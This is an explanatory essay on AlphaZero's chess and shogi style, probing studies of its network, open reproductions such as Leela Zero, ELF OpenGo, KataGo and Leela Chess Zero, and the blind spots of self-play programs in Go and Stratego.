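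By move 15, AlphaZero's knight had reached h6, close to Black's king. Three moves later, only a bishop on the far side of the board protected it, and Stockfish blocked the bishop's line with a pawn. AlphaZero left the knight there and moved a rook to the centre. The king captured the knight, which left AlphaZero a knight and a pawn behind, and AlphaZero did not soon win the material back.

AlphaZero got an exposed king to attack. On move 20 it advanced a pawn on the edge of the board to break up the pawns in front of the king. On move 25 its queen gave check from a square where a black pawn seemed able to capture it, but the pawn could not move without exposing the king to a bishop.

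The queen then went back to h1, a corner on AlphaZero's side. A queen usually does little in a corner, but here it supported a bishop that advanced on the next move. After an exchange of bishops, no pawns remained on the queen's file, which ran past Black's king. Stockfish's queen crossed the board to take a pawn on move 30 and had to return at once to defend.

The material count was misleading because it included pieces that were doing nothing. Stockfish's remaining knight stayed on its starting square until move 36, and one of its rooks never moved. Without these two pieces, which are worth 8 points together, AlphaZero was ahead by 30 to 26 when it lost its knight.

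Stockfish lost the game because one of its rooks had never moved. On move 37, AlphaZero attacked the knight in front of Stockfish's queen. The knight moved away and attacked AlphaZero's queen, the two sides traded queens, and AlphaZero's rook then captured the unmoved rook. This left material even, and AlphaZero went on to win.

Silver and colleagues say that AlphaZero sacrificed pieces for long-term advantage in several games. They suggest that its evaluation depends more on context than the rules of earlier programs did. This game fits that explanation, but it can't show that the sacrifice was correct, because Stockfish might have lost by defending badly. Silver and colleagues are also comparing AlphaZero with other programs. Human players have long given up material for a lasting attack, so the sacrifice is closer to human chess than to an evaluation based on counting pieces.

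### Recurring themes in chess and shogi

The fullest study of AlphaZero's style is *Game Changer*, a book by the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and the woman international master Natasha Regan, published in January 2019. They found that AlphaZero played for outposts, which are advanced squares where enemy pawns cannot drive a piece away. It kept its own pieces active and restricted its opponent's. When attacking the king, it advanced the pawn on the edge of the board, controlled squares of one colour, and gave up material to gain time or space or to damage the king's defences.

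AlphaZero had White in eight of the ten games that Silver and colleagues published in 2017. In all eight, it moved the pawn in front of its kingside rook to the fourth row or beyond, and in seven it had done so by move 31. All eight were wins that DeepMind had selected. They don't show how often the advance failed, or how often a grandmaster would have played it in the same positions.

In comments that DeepMind published in December 2018, Yoshiharu Habu, one of shogi's greatest champions, said that AlphaZero sometimes moved its king to the centre of the board. Shogi players normally shelter the king behind a wall of other pieces, so a king in the centre looks to them to be in danger. Habu said that the move went against shogi theory but that AlphaZero stayed in control.

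His remark is about human theory, whereas much of the praise for AlphaZero's chess was about how it differed from other programs. But he described only some of its moves and did not say how often the king went there.

### What experts made of the style

Early commentators stressed how strange AlphaZero was. Peter Heine Nielsen, a grandmaster who coached the world champion Magnus Carlsen, told Chess.com in December 2017 that he had always wondered how a superior species would play chess and felt he now knew. A World Economic Forum (2017) article from the same month described the program as having an "almost alien mindset".

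Demis Hassabis, a strong junior player before he co-founded DeepMind, used nearly the opposite word in October 2018. He wrote in *Far from being just a game*, his introduction to *Game Changer*, that AlphaZero played very differently from traditional engines, "with fluid, human-like attacking play". The two descriptions are compatible if AlphaZero resembles attacking human players more than Stockfish does but plays far better than any of them.

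Garry Kasparov wrote in *Science* on 7 December 2018 that he was pleased to see AlphaZero play in a dynamic, open style like his own. He argued that programs usually reflect the prejudices of their programmers, but AlphaZero had in effect programmed itself, so he thought its style reflected the truth.

In December 2017, The Register objected that all ten published games were wins for AlphaZero. This matters more for claims about style than about strength, because the match score counted every game, but readers could judge the style only from games that DeepMind had picked, and a spectacular win is more likely to be picked than a dull draw. The larger release of 2018 included losses, but Sadler and Habu, two of the best-known interpreters of the games, analysed them for DeepMind, and Silver and colleagues thank both in their paper.

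Hassabis was still talking about AlphaZero in August 2026, recalling in a video presented in ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) that he watched the program learn chess in a day. Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) reported that he had stepped down as chief executive earlier that month.

### When human ideas appear in the network

Researchers can also look for human ideas inside the network, which avoids relying on a few selected games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) did this on a new training run of a million steps in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. Most of them worked at DeepMind or Google, and one was the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

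The researchers defined each concept as a function that turns a position into a number. For the "bishop pair", the function gives 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Some functions, such as those for king safety and threats, came from Stockfish 8's evaluation, and the researchers wrote another 116 themselves.

They then tested whether they could read each concept from the network. Every residual block turns a position into 16,384 numbers, called activations. A *probe* multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results to predict the concept. The researchers fitted the weights on about 100,000 positions from human games and tested the probe on 30,000 others. They repeated this for all 20 blocks and many stages of the network's training.

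For concepts that take a range of values, the score is:

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The test is only meaningful if the probe is simple. A weighted sum can't work out king safety from a list of where the pieces stand, so a high score means the network has already done most of the computation.

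For many concepts, the scores were low for the raw board and for a network with random weights. They started to rise quickly after about 32,000 steps. A longer preprint, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, gives the order in which the knowledge developed:

| Training steps | Development |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | Material begins to affect the network's value |
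| 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to affect it |
| 25,000–60,000 | Standard opening moves become popular |
| 64,000 | A probe predicts Stockfish's overall evaluation with an r² above 0.75 |
| 128,000 | The network's piece values are close to the ones beginners learn |

A second training run developed in much the same way. AlphaZero learned about material first, as people who take up chess do. AlphaGo Zero similarly began with capturing stones.

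Kramnik studied 100 randomly chosen games from each of three matches between earlier and later versions of the network, and his conclusions agreed with the measurements, which he had not yet seen. He thought the version at 16,000 steps lost to the one at 32,000 because it misjudged material. In his view, the program handled king safety better at 64,000 steps, and at 128,000 it was much better at predicting which attacks would succeed. His assessment is stronger evidence than comments on famous wins, because nobody had selected the games for their beauty.

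Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics, meaning short forcing sequences, before slower positional play. The researchers tested this by having pairs of versions play each other, with 1,000 games from tactical openings and 1,000 from quiet ones for each pair. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, the program gained 365 Elo points in tactical openings and 343 in quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123. If positional skill came later, the second period should have brought a larger gain in the quiet openings. The results give his impression little support, although quiet openings lead to more draws, which can hide an improvement.

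In the 12 cases where a probe most overestimated Stockfish's score for White's position, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation ignores such captures because its search deals with them separately, while AlphaZero's network has to account for some of them itself. Another probe could predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move, so the network looks ahead a little even without a search.

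Many of the study's "human" concepts are Stockfish's versions of them, so the results also bear on the difference between human and engine play. As AlphaZero grew stronger, the probes' predictions of Stockfish's threat score first improved and then got worse. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may use this information in its early blocks and then discard it, or store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. It may also value threats differently from Stockfish.

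A high score doesn't prove that the network uses a concept when it chooses a move, because the probe may be detecting something else that usually occurs with the concept. The researchers also had to choose every concept in advance, so the probes could find only ideas that people already had.

### Training compared with five centuries of openings

McGrath and colleagues also compared AlphaZero's first moves with those in human games recorded since 1475. They measured variety as entropy in bits, where an entropy of H means the same variety as choosing equally often among 2^H moves.

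| | Entropy of the first move | Equivalent number of equally popular moves |
|---|---|---|
| People, before 1800 | 0.33 bits | 1.3 |
| People, end of the 20th century | 1.87 bits | 3.7 |
| AlphaZero, before training | 4.32 bits | 20 |
| AlphaZero, after a million steps (three runs) | 2.76 to 3.02 bits | 7 to 8 |

Early human chess players nearly always began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and later generations added alternatives. AlphaZero started with all 20 possible first moves about equally likely and then narrowed them down. It adopted the king's pawn move within about 10,000 training steps, or 1% of the run. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the combined probability it gave to four standard replies to that move rose from 20% to 80%.

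The contrast comes partly from how AlphaZero was trained. Its network began with random weights, so its early move choices had to vary widely. Its final variety partly reflects the noise and random move choices in its training games, which keep some probability on every move. The record of early human play is also thin, with only 135 games from before 1800. The direction of change is clear in both cases, but we can't conclude from the figures that AlphaZero was more open to different moves than modern players.

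The Ruy Lopez gives a better test of Kasparov's idea that AlphaZero's style reflects the truth. Black has two main replies. One is the Berlin Defence, which people long considered slightly inferior until Kramnik made it fashionable. The other is the more traditional move of a pawn to a6. The researchers trained AlphaZero four times with different random starting weights and recorded the policy's probability for each reply:

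| Run | Berlin Defence | Pawn to a6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Two of the four runs strongly preferred one reply, and the other two strongly preferred the alternative. McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between the moves, so either choice may be sound. Still, anyone who had seen only the second run might have concluded that self-play had proved the Berlin Defence superior. A strong preference in one run can be an accident of training. Such an accident could also explain why AlphaZero neglected one of the main shogi openings.

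### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) reversed the method to look for ideas that people did not already have. They started with AlphaZero's plans and looked for patterns in its activations that could explain them.

For a given position, they took the sequence of moves that the tree search preferred and compared it with worse sequences from the same search. They then looked for a list of weights, v, that satisfied:

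v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations at the same depth in the preferred and the worse sequence, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The pattern that v measures is therefore at least as strong at every depth of AlphaZero's chosen plan as in the worse one. Many lists of weights can satisfy this condition, so the method picks one that is mostly zeros. The method can also reverse the inequality to find plans that avoid something.

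The researchers concentrated on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the candidate concepts in two ways:

- **Can another program learn it?** They trained an early version of AlphaZero on example positions and tested whether it then chose the final version's move in new positions of the same kind. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
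- **Is it missing from human games?** They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of those that remained.

Of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of these concepts. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations but no explanation in words, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

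| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2.

One puzzle shows what the grandmasters had to learn. The grandmaster made a natural developing move, bringing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated it to e3. The detour, which seems to waste a move, prepares a sacrifice four moves later, when White would give up the queen for a knight and a bishop (9 points for 6). The sacrifice works only because the advanced pawn has weakened Black's king, and White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

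Chess players already know how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen. Schut and colleagues see the novelty in combining such ideas in positions where people would not expect them. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's lines and two of four afterwards. They called one of the plans useful but "not natural".

The researchers describe the experiment as a proof of concept. It had only four participants, and some puzzles may have been harder than others. Seeing AlphaZero's answers might also have prompted the grandmasters to look for surprising moves in general. When the researchers taught the early version of AlphaZero, they controlled for this kind of effect by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. No grandmaster studied random positions, so the experiment can't separate learning a particular concept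 from getting used to AlphaZero's style of play.

The average gain is also less certain than the paper suggests. The paper reports a gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if scores rose on 8 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would then be at most about 2.7 times its standard error, rather than about seven times.

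Outsiders can't settle the matter, because the researchers withheld the individual answers to protect the grandmasters' privacy and could not share AlphaZero's code or games.

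## Repeating the result outside DeepMind

DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero, so anyone who wanted to check the main result had to build a program from the papers. Four open projects did this on a large scale, three in Go and one in chess. All started from random weights and learned from self-play.

| Program | Hardware for self-play | Games | Time | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
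| Leela Zero (Go) | Volunteers' computers, usually more than 500 | No complete public record | 2017–2021 | Passed ELF OpenGo, partly by training on ELF's games |
| ELF OpenGo (Go) | 2,000 graphics processors | 20 million | 16 days | An early version beat top professionals 20–0 |
| KataGo (Go) | At most 28 graphics processors | 4.2 million | 19 days | Won about 60% of games against ELF OpenGo |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | Volunteers' computers | 2.5 billion by June 2025 | Since 2018 | Beat Stockfish in the TCEC finals of 2019 and 2020 |

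### Leela Zero

Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, released Leela Zero on 25 October 2017, a week after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. He followed the paper's network design and training loop closely. Volunteers supplied the computing power by running a program that downloaded the latest network, used it to play games and sent those games to a central server.

The first network had a single layer with 8 filters. The project moved to larger networks in stages and ended with 40 blocks of 256 filters, the size of AlphaGo Zero's larger network. Small networks play games much faster, so starting small saved computation early on, when play was weak anyway.

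Leela Zero also changed how the search treats untried moves. AlphaGo Zero gives them an average value of 0, which makes them all look very bad in a position worth 0.8 and very good in one worth −0.8. Leela Zero starts an untried move slightly below the value of the current position, and KataGo later did much the same.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* reports that bugs slowed learning in the first 10–15% of Leela Zero's run. The program recovered, and its last networks were much stronger than ELF OpenGo. By then it had also trained on games from ELF's networks, so its final strength is not independent evidence. But Leela Zero finished third in an international computer tournament in April 2018, before Facebook released ELF.

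### ELF OpenGo

Facebook (2018) set out to reproduce AlphaGo Zero and released its program, with a trained network, on 2 May 2018. Four professionals from the world's top 30 played five games each against the program, and it won all 20. The professionals had no time limit, while the program had 50 seconds per move on one graphics processor. One of the four, Shin Jinseo, was ranked fifth at the time. Eight years later, he beat KataGo with a two-stone handicap.

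Twenty wins in a row imply a lead of at least about 300 Elo points. But Facebook's engineers had changed the code while that network was training, so even they could not repeat the run. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) therefore trained a second network from scratch and documented the process in *ELF OpenGo*. It was about 150 Elo points stronger than the network that had beaten the professionals. The second network never played the professionals, but its lead over one that won every game against them is good evidence that it was superhuman.

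The team had to work out several settings that DeepMind's papers left out or left unclear:

- **The constant c in the search formula.** Tian and colleagues tried 0.5, 1.5 and 5 in shortened training runs, and 1.5 worked best. DeepMind's pseudocode later gave a formula for c.
- **The virtual loss.** The program runs several simulations at once, and each one temporarily counts a loss for the moves it is following, so that the others explore elsewhere. The team counted one loss. With a setting of 0.1, the program won only 22% of its games against the version that used 1, which is a deficit of about 220 Elo points.
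- **The policy target late in the game.** AlphaGo Zero always plays the most visited move after move 30, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the training target also changes there. Tian and colleagues kept using the visit shares throughout.

Other problems appeared only during training. Early on, the network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon. Those games then entered the training data as wins for White, which could have reinforced the error. The team fixed this by training on equal numbers of wins for each colour.

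On another occasion, the researchers accidentally divided the weight of the policy term in the loss by 362. The network still reached amateur dan level but then hardly improved. This suggests that a Go program needs to learn from the search's choice of moves as well as from the results of games.

Tian and colleagues also compared the training procedures of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero by training a small network with each for 12 hours on equal hardware. The AlphaZero version won 100–0. This result is less decisive than it looks, because in Facebook's version of the AlphaGo Zero procedure, machines threw away unfinished games whenever a new network arrived. On the team's full system, that procedure produced less than a fifth as many games as AlphaZero's. These delays may have done more harm than requiring each new network to win a test match. KataGo also required new networks to win at least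 100 of 200 test games, and it still learned very efficiently.

ELF OpenGo did not reproduce the smooth improvement that DeepMind had reported for AlphaGo Zero. Its results against fixed opponents fluctuated throughout training. A rating based on games between neighbouring versions still rose fairly steadily, because it goes up whenever a network beats the one before it. But a rating based on games among all the versions showed a loss of strength between 300,000 and 400,000 training steps. Steady progress against recent versions is therefore weak evidence that a program has kept all its earlier skills.

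The main obstacle for other researchers was hardware. Facebook (2019) expected that most of them could not repeat its run even with the code, so it also published the run's 20 million games and 1,500 intermediate networks.

### How KataGo cut the cost

David Wu, KataGo's designer, reduced the computation enough for a much smaller group to repeat the result. ELF OpenGo's best network took about 74 years of graphics processor time, counting each processor separately. KataGo passed it after about 1.4 years, a saving of about 50 times. Wu also compared the two by counting network evaluations and adjusting for the size of each network, which removes differences in hardware, and again found a factor of about 50. (He puts AlphaZero's training at 41 TPU-years, which fits neither of DeepMind's published Go runs, so ELF is the safer comparison.)

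KataGo's network started small and grew, as Leela Zero's had. The first version had 6 blocks of 96 filters, and each evaluation took about one twenty-fourth as much computation as in the final version, which had 20 blocks of 256. Wu kept AlphaZero's basic loop but made six further changes.

The network's value prediction learns from one result per game, so it benefits from many quick games. The policy needs long searches, because a short one seldom finds anything that the network has not already suggested. AlphaZero compromised with 800 simulations per move. KataGo instead varied the number, at first running 600 simulations on a random quarter of its moves and 100 on the rest. It trained only on positions that got the longer search.

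A 200-move game with 600 simulations per move requires 120,000 simulations. KataGo's mixture, with 600 simulations for 50 of the moves and 100 for the other 150, requires 45,000. The same computation then produces 2.7 times as many games and results, while the number of fully searched positions falls only by a third, from 200 to 133.

**Testing unlikely moves properly.** AlphaZero's noise leads the search to try neglected moves, but one bad evaluation can end the trial too early. KataGo guarantees each move that the search has tried at the root a minimum number of simulations:

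minimum = √(2 · P · total visits)

A move with a P of 0.1 after noise is added gets at least 11 of the first 600 simulations. Most such moves turn out to be bad, but AlphaZero's training target would still include their visits. KataGo subtracts the forced visits from the target unless the search would have made them anyway.

Convolutional layers pass information across the board slowly. At several points in the network, KataGo calculates the average and maximum of some filters' outputs over the whole board and makes these values available at every point on it. This helps with ko fights, in which a threat in one corner can decide a capture in another.

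KataGo's network also learns to predict the opponent's next move. KataGo never uses this prediction to choose a move, but learning to make it improves the rest of the network.

**Predicting ownership and score.** At the end of each game, the program records who owns each of the 361 points and the winning margin. The network learns to predict both, which gives it more detailed feedback than the result alone. The combined ownership error across the board has the same weight in training as the error in predicting the winner. The extra predictions still helped when the test runs had reached roughly professional strength.

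KataGo's Go-specific input marks groups with one, two or three liberties, stones that a ladder can capture, and areas that are safe whatever the opponent does. Wu also added two small shortcuts for finishing games.

To measure each change, Wu removed it and trained for about two days:

| Removed | Kind of change | Training needed for the same strength |
|---|---|---|
| Varied search effort | General | 1.37 times |
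| Minimum simulations and corrected targets | General | 1.25 times |
| Whole-board information | General | 1.60 times |
| Prediction of the reply | General | 1.30 times |
| Ownership and score predictions | Go-specific | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific input and shortcuts | Go-specific | 1.55 times |

The general changes together save a factor of about 3.6 and the Go-specific ones about 2.6, which multiply to about 9. That leaves a factor of more than 5 unexplained in the comparison with ELF. Wu thinks the short tests understate the savings, since several changes became more useful as training went on, and that differences in engineering explain some of the rest.

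### Knowledge of Go without human games

KataGo restored some of the knowledge that DeepMind had removed, but not human games. A program can work out liberties and ladders from the rules, which also determine ownership and score at the end of the game. With this information, the network doesn't have to discover calculations that a programmer can write down, but it still has to learn which move to play.

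People still had to know that these calculations were worth including. Beginners learn to count liberties and read ladders because both matter in almost every game, and earlier Go programs used similar inputs for the same reason. Human experience influenced what KataGo could learn easily, even though its training data contained no human play.

This supports part of each side's argument about the blank slate. Built-in knowledge is valuable, as Marcus argued, since the program without the Go-specific input needed about 50% more training. But that program also kept improving with only the stones, recent moves and rules, so DeepMind was right that a program can do without such knowledge. Two days of training was too short to show whether the two versions would have ended at the same strength.

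The experiments also leave open whether human games would have further reduced the computation KataGo needed, because Wu did not test starting from them. But the usual practical argument for using human games is that self-play takes too much computation, and KataGo weakened that argument. Wu reports that several people used his code to get from random play to strong amateur level in days on a single graphics processor.

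### Leela Chess Zero and the return of Stockfish

Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, led a team that adapted Leela Zero's code to chess and announced the project in January 2018. Leela Chess Zero entered TCEC that April and played 28 games, winning only one, when the opponent's program crashed. The team adopted details from DeepMind's *Science* paper after it appeared in December. In May 2019, Leela beat Stockfish 53½–46½ in the TCEC final.

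That win answered some of the objections to DeepMind's matches. An independent organiser ran the event, both programs played from set openings, and Stockfish's developers could enter their latest version. But Leela took far longer to train than the nine hours AlphaZero spent on chess, because its volunteers had far less computing power than DeepMind's 5,000 TPUs.

In their 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, and they questioned the common belief that alpha-beta search was inherently better for chess. But AlphaZero differed from Stockfish in both its search and its evaluation, so the matches could not show which mattered more.

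In 2020 Stockfish's developers kept alpha-beta search and changed only the evaluation, adding a small neural network called NNUE. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update its previous calculation instead of starting again. This makes the network fast enough for a search that examines millions of positions a second on ordinary processors.

The table shows several TCEC finals between the two programs, each over 100 games:

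| Final | Stockfish's evaluation | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Handcrafted | 50½ | 49½ |
| May 2019 | Handcrafted | 46½ | 53½ |
| April 2020 | Handcrafted | 47½ | 52½ |
| July 2020 | Handcrafted | 53½ | 46½ |
| October 2020 | Neural | 54½ | 45½ |
| October 2023 | Neural | 52 | 48 |
| September 2025 | Neural | 57½ | 42½ |

Stockfish had already regained the title in July 2020, before it had a neural evaluation, so the new network can't explain that win. Stockfish has won every season since. Leela's victories showed that alpha-beta search was not inherently better than AlphaZero's search, but Stockfish's record gives no reason to think it is worse. The hardware also complicates this comparison. In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* (2026), a TalkChess member asked whether it was fair to match Stockfish on 512 processor threads against Leela on eight graphics processors.

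Stockfish remained the leading chess program in 2026. It beat a newcomer called Reckless 59–41 in the TCEC final that ended in April, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Leela finished third in the qualifying division, where it scored 50% against Stockfish. But Uri Blass, a regular on TalkChess, pointed out in *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026) that the division has too few games for its results to mean much.

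Learned evaluation has lasted better than AlphaZero's search, and much of Stockfish's evaluation comes from Leela. For version 14, the Stockfish team trained its network on billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions evaluated by Stockfish. In the notes for Stockfish 17, the team called Leela's data "essential". For version 19, released in 2026, the team used a strong Leela network to score all of the hundreds of billions of positions in the training data. Stockfish, the best chess program, therefore combines a search designed by people with an evaluation derived from self-play.

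### Stratego, where the pieces are hidden

Stratego is a board game in which two players, each with an army of 40 pieces, try to capture the other's flag. Each player arranges the pieces in secret, and the opponent learns what a piece is only when it fights. Each army has more than 10³³ possible arrangements.

AlphaZero's search cannot start from the current position in Stratego, because the player does not fully know it. Bluffing causes a second problem. If a player advances only strong pieces, the opponent learns to retreat from any piece that advances, and the player can then gain by advancing a weak one. If the player bluffs too often, the opponent starts to attack. A good player needs the right mixture of moves, and ordinary self-play can keep cycling between strategies without finding it.

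DeepMind's own Stratego program, DeepNash, did not use tree search, as DeepMind (2022) explained. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, brought search back in a different form. Their program, Ataraxos, also starts from random play and uses no human games, but it differs from AlphaZero at each stage:

1. **Self-play without search.** One network arranges the pieces and another chooses the moves. Both learn by making choices that led to wins more likely, as AlphaGo Fan's policy did in its self-play stage.
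2. **Damped learning.** Training penalises the networks for moving too far from random choices and limits the size of each change. At first the pull towards randomness is strong and the changes are large. Both shrink as training continues, which keeps the program from chasing its own latest bluff.
3. **Guessing the hidden pieces.** A third network learns from the finished self-play games, where the true pieces are on record, to estimate what the opponent's pieces are.
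4. **Search during a match.** Before each move, Ataraxos draws possible arrangements from those estimates, plays each candidate move forward for up to 40 turns and averages the network's values. It then adjusts the policy slightly and picks a move at random from the result.

The last adjustment has to be small. In tests, the search raised the move network's rating by about 120 Elo points. When the researchers removed the penalty for departing from that network's policy, the program fell about 360 points below the network playing alone. The search was then choosing moves that exploited the network's tendencies, which other opponents did not share.

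In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The games took place over three weeks, and Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, so he had time to look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. At that year's world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

Training took 163 million games and would cost less than $8,000 at 2025 rental prices, not counting the preceding research. Sokota and colleagues estimate, partly from the memory of a DeepNash developer, that DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million to train. DeepNash used 34 times as many games and lost to most of the top players it met at the 2023 world championship. The two programs have never played each other because DeepNash's code no longer works.

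The same techniques produced record results in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. Self-play from random weights can therefore work without full information, though not with AlphaZero's search. It still needs a simulator, and Sokota and colleagues expect their approach to be practical only where people can build one about as fast and accurate as the one for Stratego, which processes millions of positions a second.

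## Looking for what self-play missed

AlphaGo Zero didn't copy human habits, but it could learn only from positions that its own play reached. If a network gives a good move almost no probability, the search seldom tries the move and few training games contain it. The network is then trained on few of the positions that follow, so its value estimates there stay unreliable, and the search can keep neglecting the move for the rest of the run.

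KataGo's notes on its methods describe how such an error can reinforce itself. If the search keeps undervaluing a tactic, the training data fill up with examples of the same misjudgement, and the policy's probability for the move falls almost to zero. Exploration noise can still make the search try the move, but the same network then evaluates the positions that follow.

The notes show three positions in which an older KataGo network gave the correct moves probabilities of 0.11%, 0.03% and 0.008%. Under AlphaGo Zero's search formula, if the exploration constant c is 1 and the favoured move's average value stays at 0.10, a move at 0.008% is first simulated only after about 1.6 million other simulations. The three correct moves still ranked above almost every pointless move, so since 2020 KataGo has directed half of its noise towards moves like them. Its designer lacked the computing power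 to confirm that this helps.

### Ladders

In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones by leaving it a single liberty after every move. Here Black (B) is chasing five white stones (W), whose last liberty is F5:

```
7  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
6  .  .  .  .  B  .  .
5  .  .  .  B  W  .  .
4  .  .  B  W  W  B  .
3  .  B  W  W  B  .  .
2  .  .  B  B  .  .  .
1  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
   A  B  C  D  E  F  G
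```

If White extends to F5, the group has two liberties, F6 and G5. Black takes one, White extends to the other, and the same shape repeats further up and to the right. On an otherwise empty board, this continues until White reaches the edge and runs out of liberties, and Black captures the whole group. But if another white stone is in the path, the group connects to it and escapes, and Black's scattered stones become easy to attack.

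A ladder that crosses a 19 × 19 board takes about 60 moves, and a single stone at the far end can decide the outcome. Beginners can trace its diagonal path by eye, but AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only late in training, which surprised Silver and colleagues.

The search adds one position to its tree per simulation, so it needs about 60 simulations along this one line to reach the end. It will turn to other moves sooner if the network rates the line as bad. The network's small filters also have to pass information across the whole board. And in self-play, both sides share the network's mistakes. If the network rates White's stones as lost when a distant white stone would save them, White usually abandons them, so the game never shows that they could have escaped.

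Tian and colleagues tested ELF OpenGo on 100 ladder positions throughout its training. Its performance on them fluctuated widely. It generally improved while the learning rate stayed fixed, worsened after each cut, and then recovered. Running 6,400 simulations per move instead of 1,600 usually helped, but the program still made mistakes late in training.

The weakness also appeared in the program's games against professionals. Its estimated chance of winning sometimes dropped suddenly, which Tian and colleagues attribute to weaknesses such as ladders. The professionals could not hold on to the advantages they gained. A program can therefore be superhuman and still have a weakness that a beginner would notice.

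Tian and colleagues concluded that ELF OpenGo never fully mastered ladders. They suspected that convolutional networks memorise particular ladders instead of learning the general rule, but they did not test another kind of network.

Human games might not have solved the problem. Strong players seldom play out a ladder they can see will fail, so their games contain few examples. AlphaGo Fan's designers trained it on human games and still gave it the outcome of ladders as an input.

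### Starting from positions that people chose

The flying dagger joseki, which Shin Jinseo played against KataGo in 2026, was already a known problem for the program in 2020. In self-play, both sides can avoid a joseki by choosing a simpler one, so a program that slightly favors the alternatives gets little practice with it, even though human opponents may still play it.

KataGo's developers responded by starting some training games from positions that hadn't come from its own play. *Experimental Neural Nets*, the release notes for the resulting networks, puts the share of human and other external data at 5–10%. Some positions came with a "hint", an unexpected and possibly good move that the search had to examine more deeply. KataGo then continued the game against itself, so its training targets still came from self-play.

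The developers hoped that the new networks would handle the flying dagger much better, though still imperfectly. They also warned that the networks might be slightly weaker in pure self-play, perhaps because they had to learn shapes that rarely came up there.

In KataGo's training history, the 40-block network's rating hardly changed when the developers introduced outside data. It was 1,687 Elo after 117 days without such data, then 1,698, 1,680 and 1,690 over the next four weeks, as they tried different ways of using the data. The developers called the results mixed and credited the large gains that followed to a lower learning rate. But the ratings are a poor test of whether the outside data worked, because they come from games between KataGo networks, which may seldom reach the positions the data was meant to help with.

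*Updates and a New Run*, a 2019 post by Jane Street, the trading firm that supported KataGo, describes a more extreme experiment. It used problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider this problem the hardest ever composed for Go, and some early choices in it matter 100 moves later. Programs trained on ordinary games missed many of the key moves.

KataGo trained on the problem for a week on 28 graphics processors. About 70% of its games began from the problem or from later positions in it, taken from human solutions and the program's own preferred lines. The developers did not tell it which moves people thought best. It rediscovered most of the surprising human moves and suggested three new ones. The best human line had Black winning by 3 points, while KataGo's moves appeared to let White win by 1 or 2.

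Here, KataGo used human positions to reach a part of the game that it would hardly have reached alone, and self-play then improved on the human analysis.

*Igo Hatsuyôron 120 (2021)*, a detailed analysis of the problem, describes the same kind of gap within it, in a variation that KataGo had apparently explored little in training. KataGo made mistakes in about half of a series of self-play games starting from that variation, and more search did not reliably reduce them.

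### Weak opponents that beat strong programs

Adding positions helps only if someone knows which ones a program misjudges. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for such positions by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could use KataGo's network to predict replies but could not see the weights. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

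| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best people at 4,096 simulations. At 10 million, it needs more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Search therefore helps, but it is not a practical cure. (With 50 games, the true rate behind the 72% could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.)

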